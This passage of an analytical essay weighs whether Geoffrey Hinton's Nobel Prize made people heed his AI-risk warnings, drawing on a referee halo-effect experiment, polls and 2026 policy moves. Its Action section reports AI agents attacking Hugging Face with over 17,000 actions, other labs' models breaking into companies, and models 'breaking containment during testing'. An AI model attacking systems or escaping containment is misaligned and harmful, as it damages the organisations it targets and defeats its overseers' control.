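Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, responded to the award by telling Hinton on X that he was glad to have "a mind like yours developing safe and responsible AI", the University of Toronto reported. The message was gracious but did not commit his government to any action.

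### Attention

Strangers stopped Hinton in the street, and in December 2024 the University of Toronto described a torrent of requests for him to give interviews, appear on podcasts and read academic papers. This is good evidence that he was getting attention, even though it comes from Hinton and his own university. He was well known before the prize, so some of the requests would have come anyway. People who wanted a selfie or comments on a draft also may not have thought about the existential threat.

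### Belief

The best evidence that a laureate's name can change what people believe comes from an experiment on academic referees, the experts who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a finance paper written by two members of the research team. They were Vernon Smith, who had won the 2002 economics prize and had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university who had 42.

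The journal's editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Each saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's or neither. The authors had kept the paper off the internet, so referees couldn't look up who wrote it. The main comparison uses 313 reports from referees whose invitations named no author, so if they saw a name, they first saw it on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Referees who recommended rejection | Referees who recommended acceptance or minor revision |
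|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| No name | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Vernon Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Referees who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, although every referee had the same data and conclusions. Researchers who answered an invitation were more likely to agree to review when it named Smith (38.5%) than when it named nobody (30.7%). Huber and colleagues attribute the results to a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things one hasn't checked. They doubt that the referees were flattering Smith, because he would never learn who had written the reports.

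These are very large effects on people whose job was to judge the paper on its merits. Citizens judging a warning are in a different position. Referees can read the whole argument, while most citizens can't check a claim about future AI and may rely even more on the speaker's reputation. But citizens also have political loyalties and hear from people who contradict Hinton, such as LeCun and Huang. In the interview that Constantin describes, Hinton insulted Donald Trump, which is unlikely to have won him many Republican listeners.

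A bigger difficulty in applying the result to Hinton is that the experiment compared a famous laureate, Smith, with an unknown, Inoua, and Smith had many advantages besides the prize. For Hinton, the relevant comparison is between his credibility with the prize and without it. By September 2024 he already had a Turing Award, a famous nickname and a well-publicised resignation from Google, so the prize probably added much less to his credibility than Smith's name added to that paper.

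Not every mark of status influences readers. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied the prestige of the author's country and university. They found only weak signs that either affected the ratings.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults, two days before it released its statement on superintelligence. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), 64% wanted efforts to develop superhuman AI either banned outright or suspended until someone proves the technology safe. We can't tell from a single poll whether that share rose after Hinton won the Nobel Prize, let alone because of it. A better test would be to give people the same warning from Hinton, describing him as a Nobel laureate to some, the godfather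 of AI to others and a Toronto professor to the rest, and then ask how much they believed it.

### Action

A year after the award, governments had not done much of what Hinton wanted. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025), the host introduced an interview with him by saying that his warnings were getting more dire by the day while the industry kept growing, and that most governments, including Canada's, "seem reluctant to get in the way". Transformer had also expected the laureates behind the red lines to struggle to turn words into action.

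Politicians and companies took further steps on AI safety in 2026. At the end of September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate how companies test and release models, with a system for reporting incidents. The same month, six companies including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House on voluntary safety measures, though Reuters noted that the accord had no formal means of enforcement. In October, the European Union's technology chief told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI.

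Crediting the prize with this would be a mistake. Hinton had been a laureate for a year when the interviewer found Canada reluctant, and for almost two years when Solomon proposed his board. Between those two points, AI models began breaking into real companies. OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions in their attack on Hugging Face in July, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models, and The Canadian Press reported that rogue agents had contributed to widespread public alarm.

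Some AI labs had also called on governments to regulate them to slow development, The Irish Times reported. According to Fortune (2026), a July letter about slowing AI came in the wake of the Hugging Face attack. The October letter that Hinton put his name to was also a response to the break-ins. David Lie, a Toronto professor who signed it, told BetaKit that he and his colleagues drafted it because models were "breaking containment during testing".

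The prize may still have helped, though this is hard to measure, by making people readier to accept Hinton's interpretation of the break-ins than LeCun's. LeCun argued that they were mainly engineering failures and not a sign of existential risk. Hinton told CNN that as AI gets smarter, we will see more complex intentions and "more and more ability to escape control". If the prize did make people favor Hinton's view, it had some influence on what governments did next. But reporters were asking the "godfather of AI" for his opinion long before he was a laureate, and they might well have asked him anyway.

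Hinton doesn't seem to be relying on his credibility to bring about regulation. In November 2026, two years after he hoped the prize would help people believe him, he warned that governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident, according to TechRadar.
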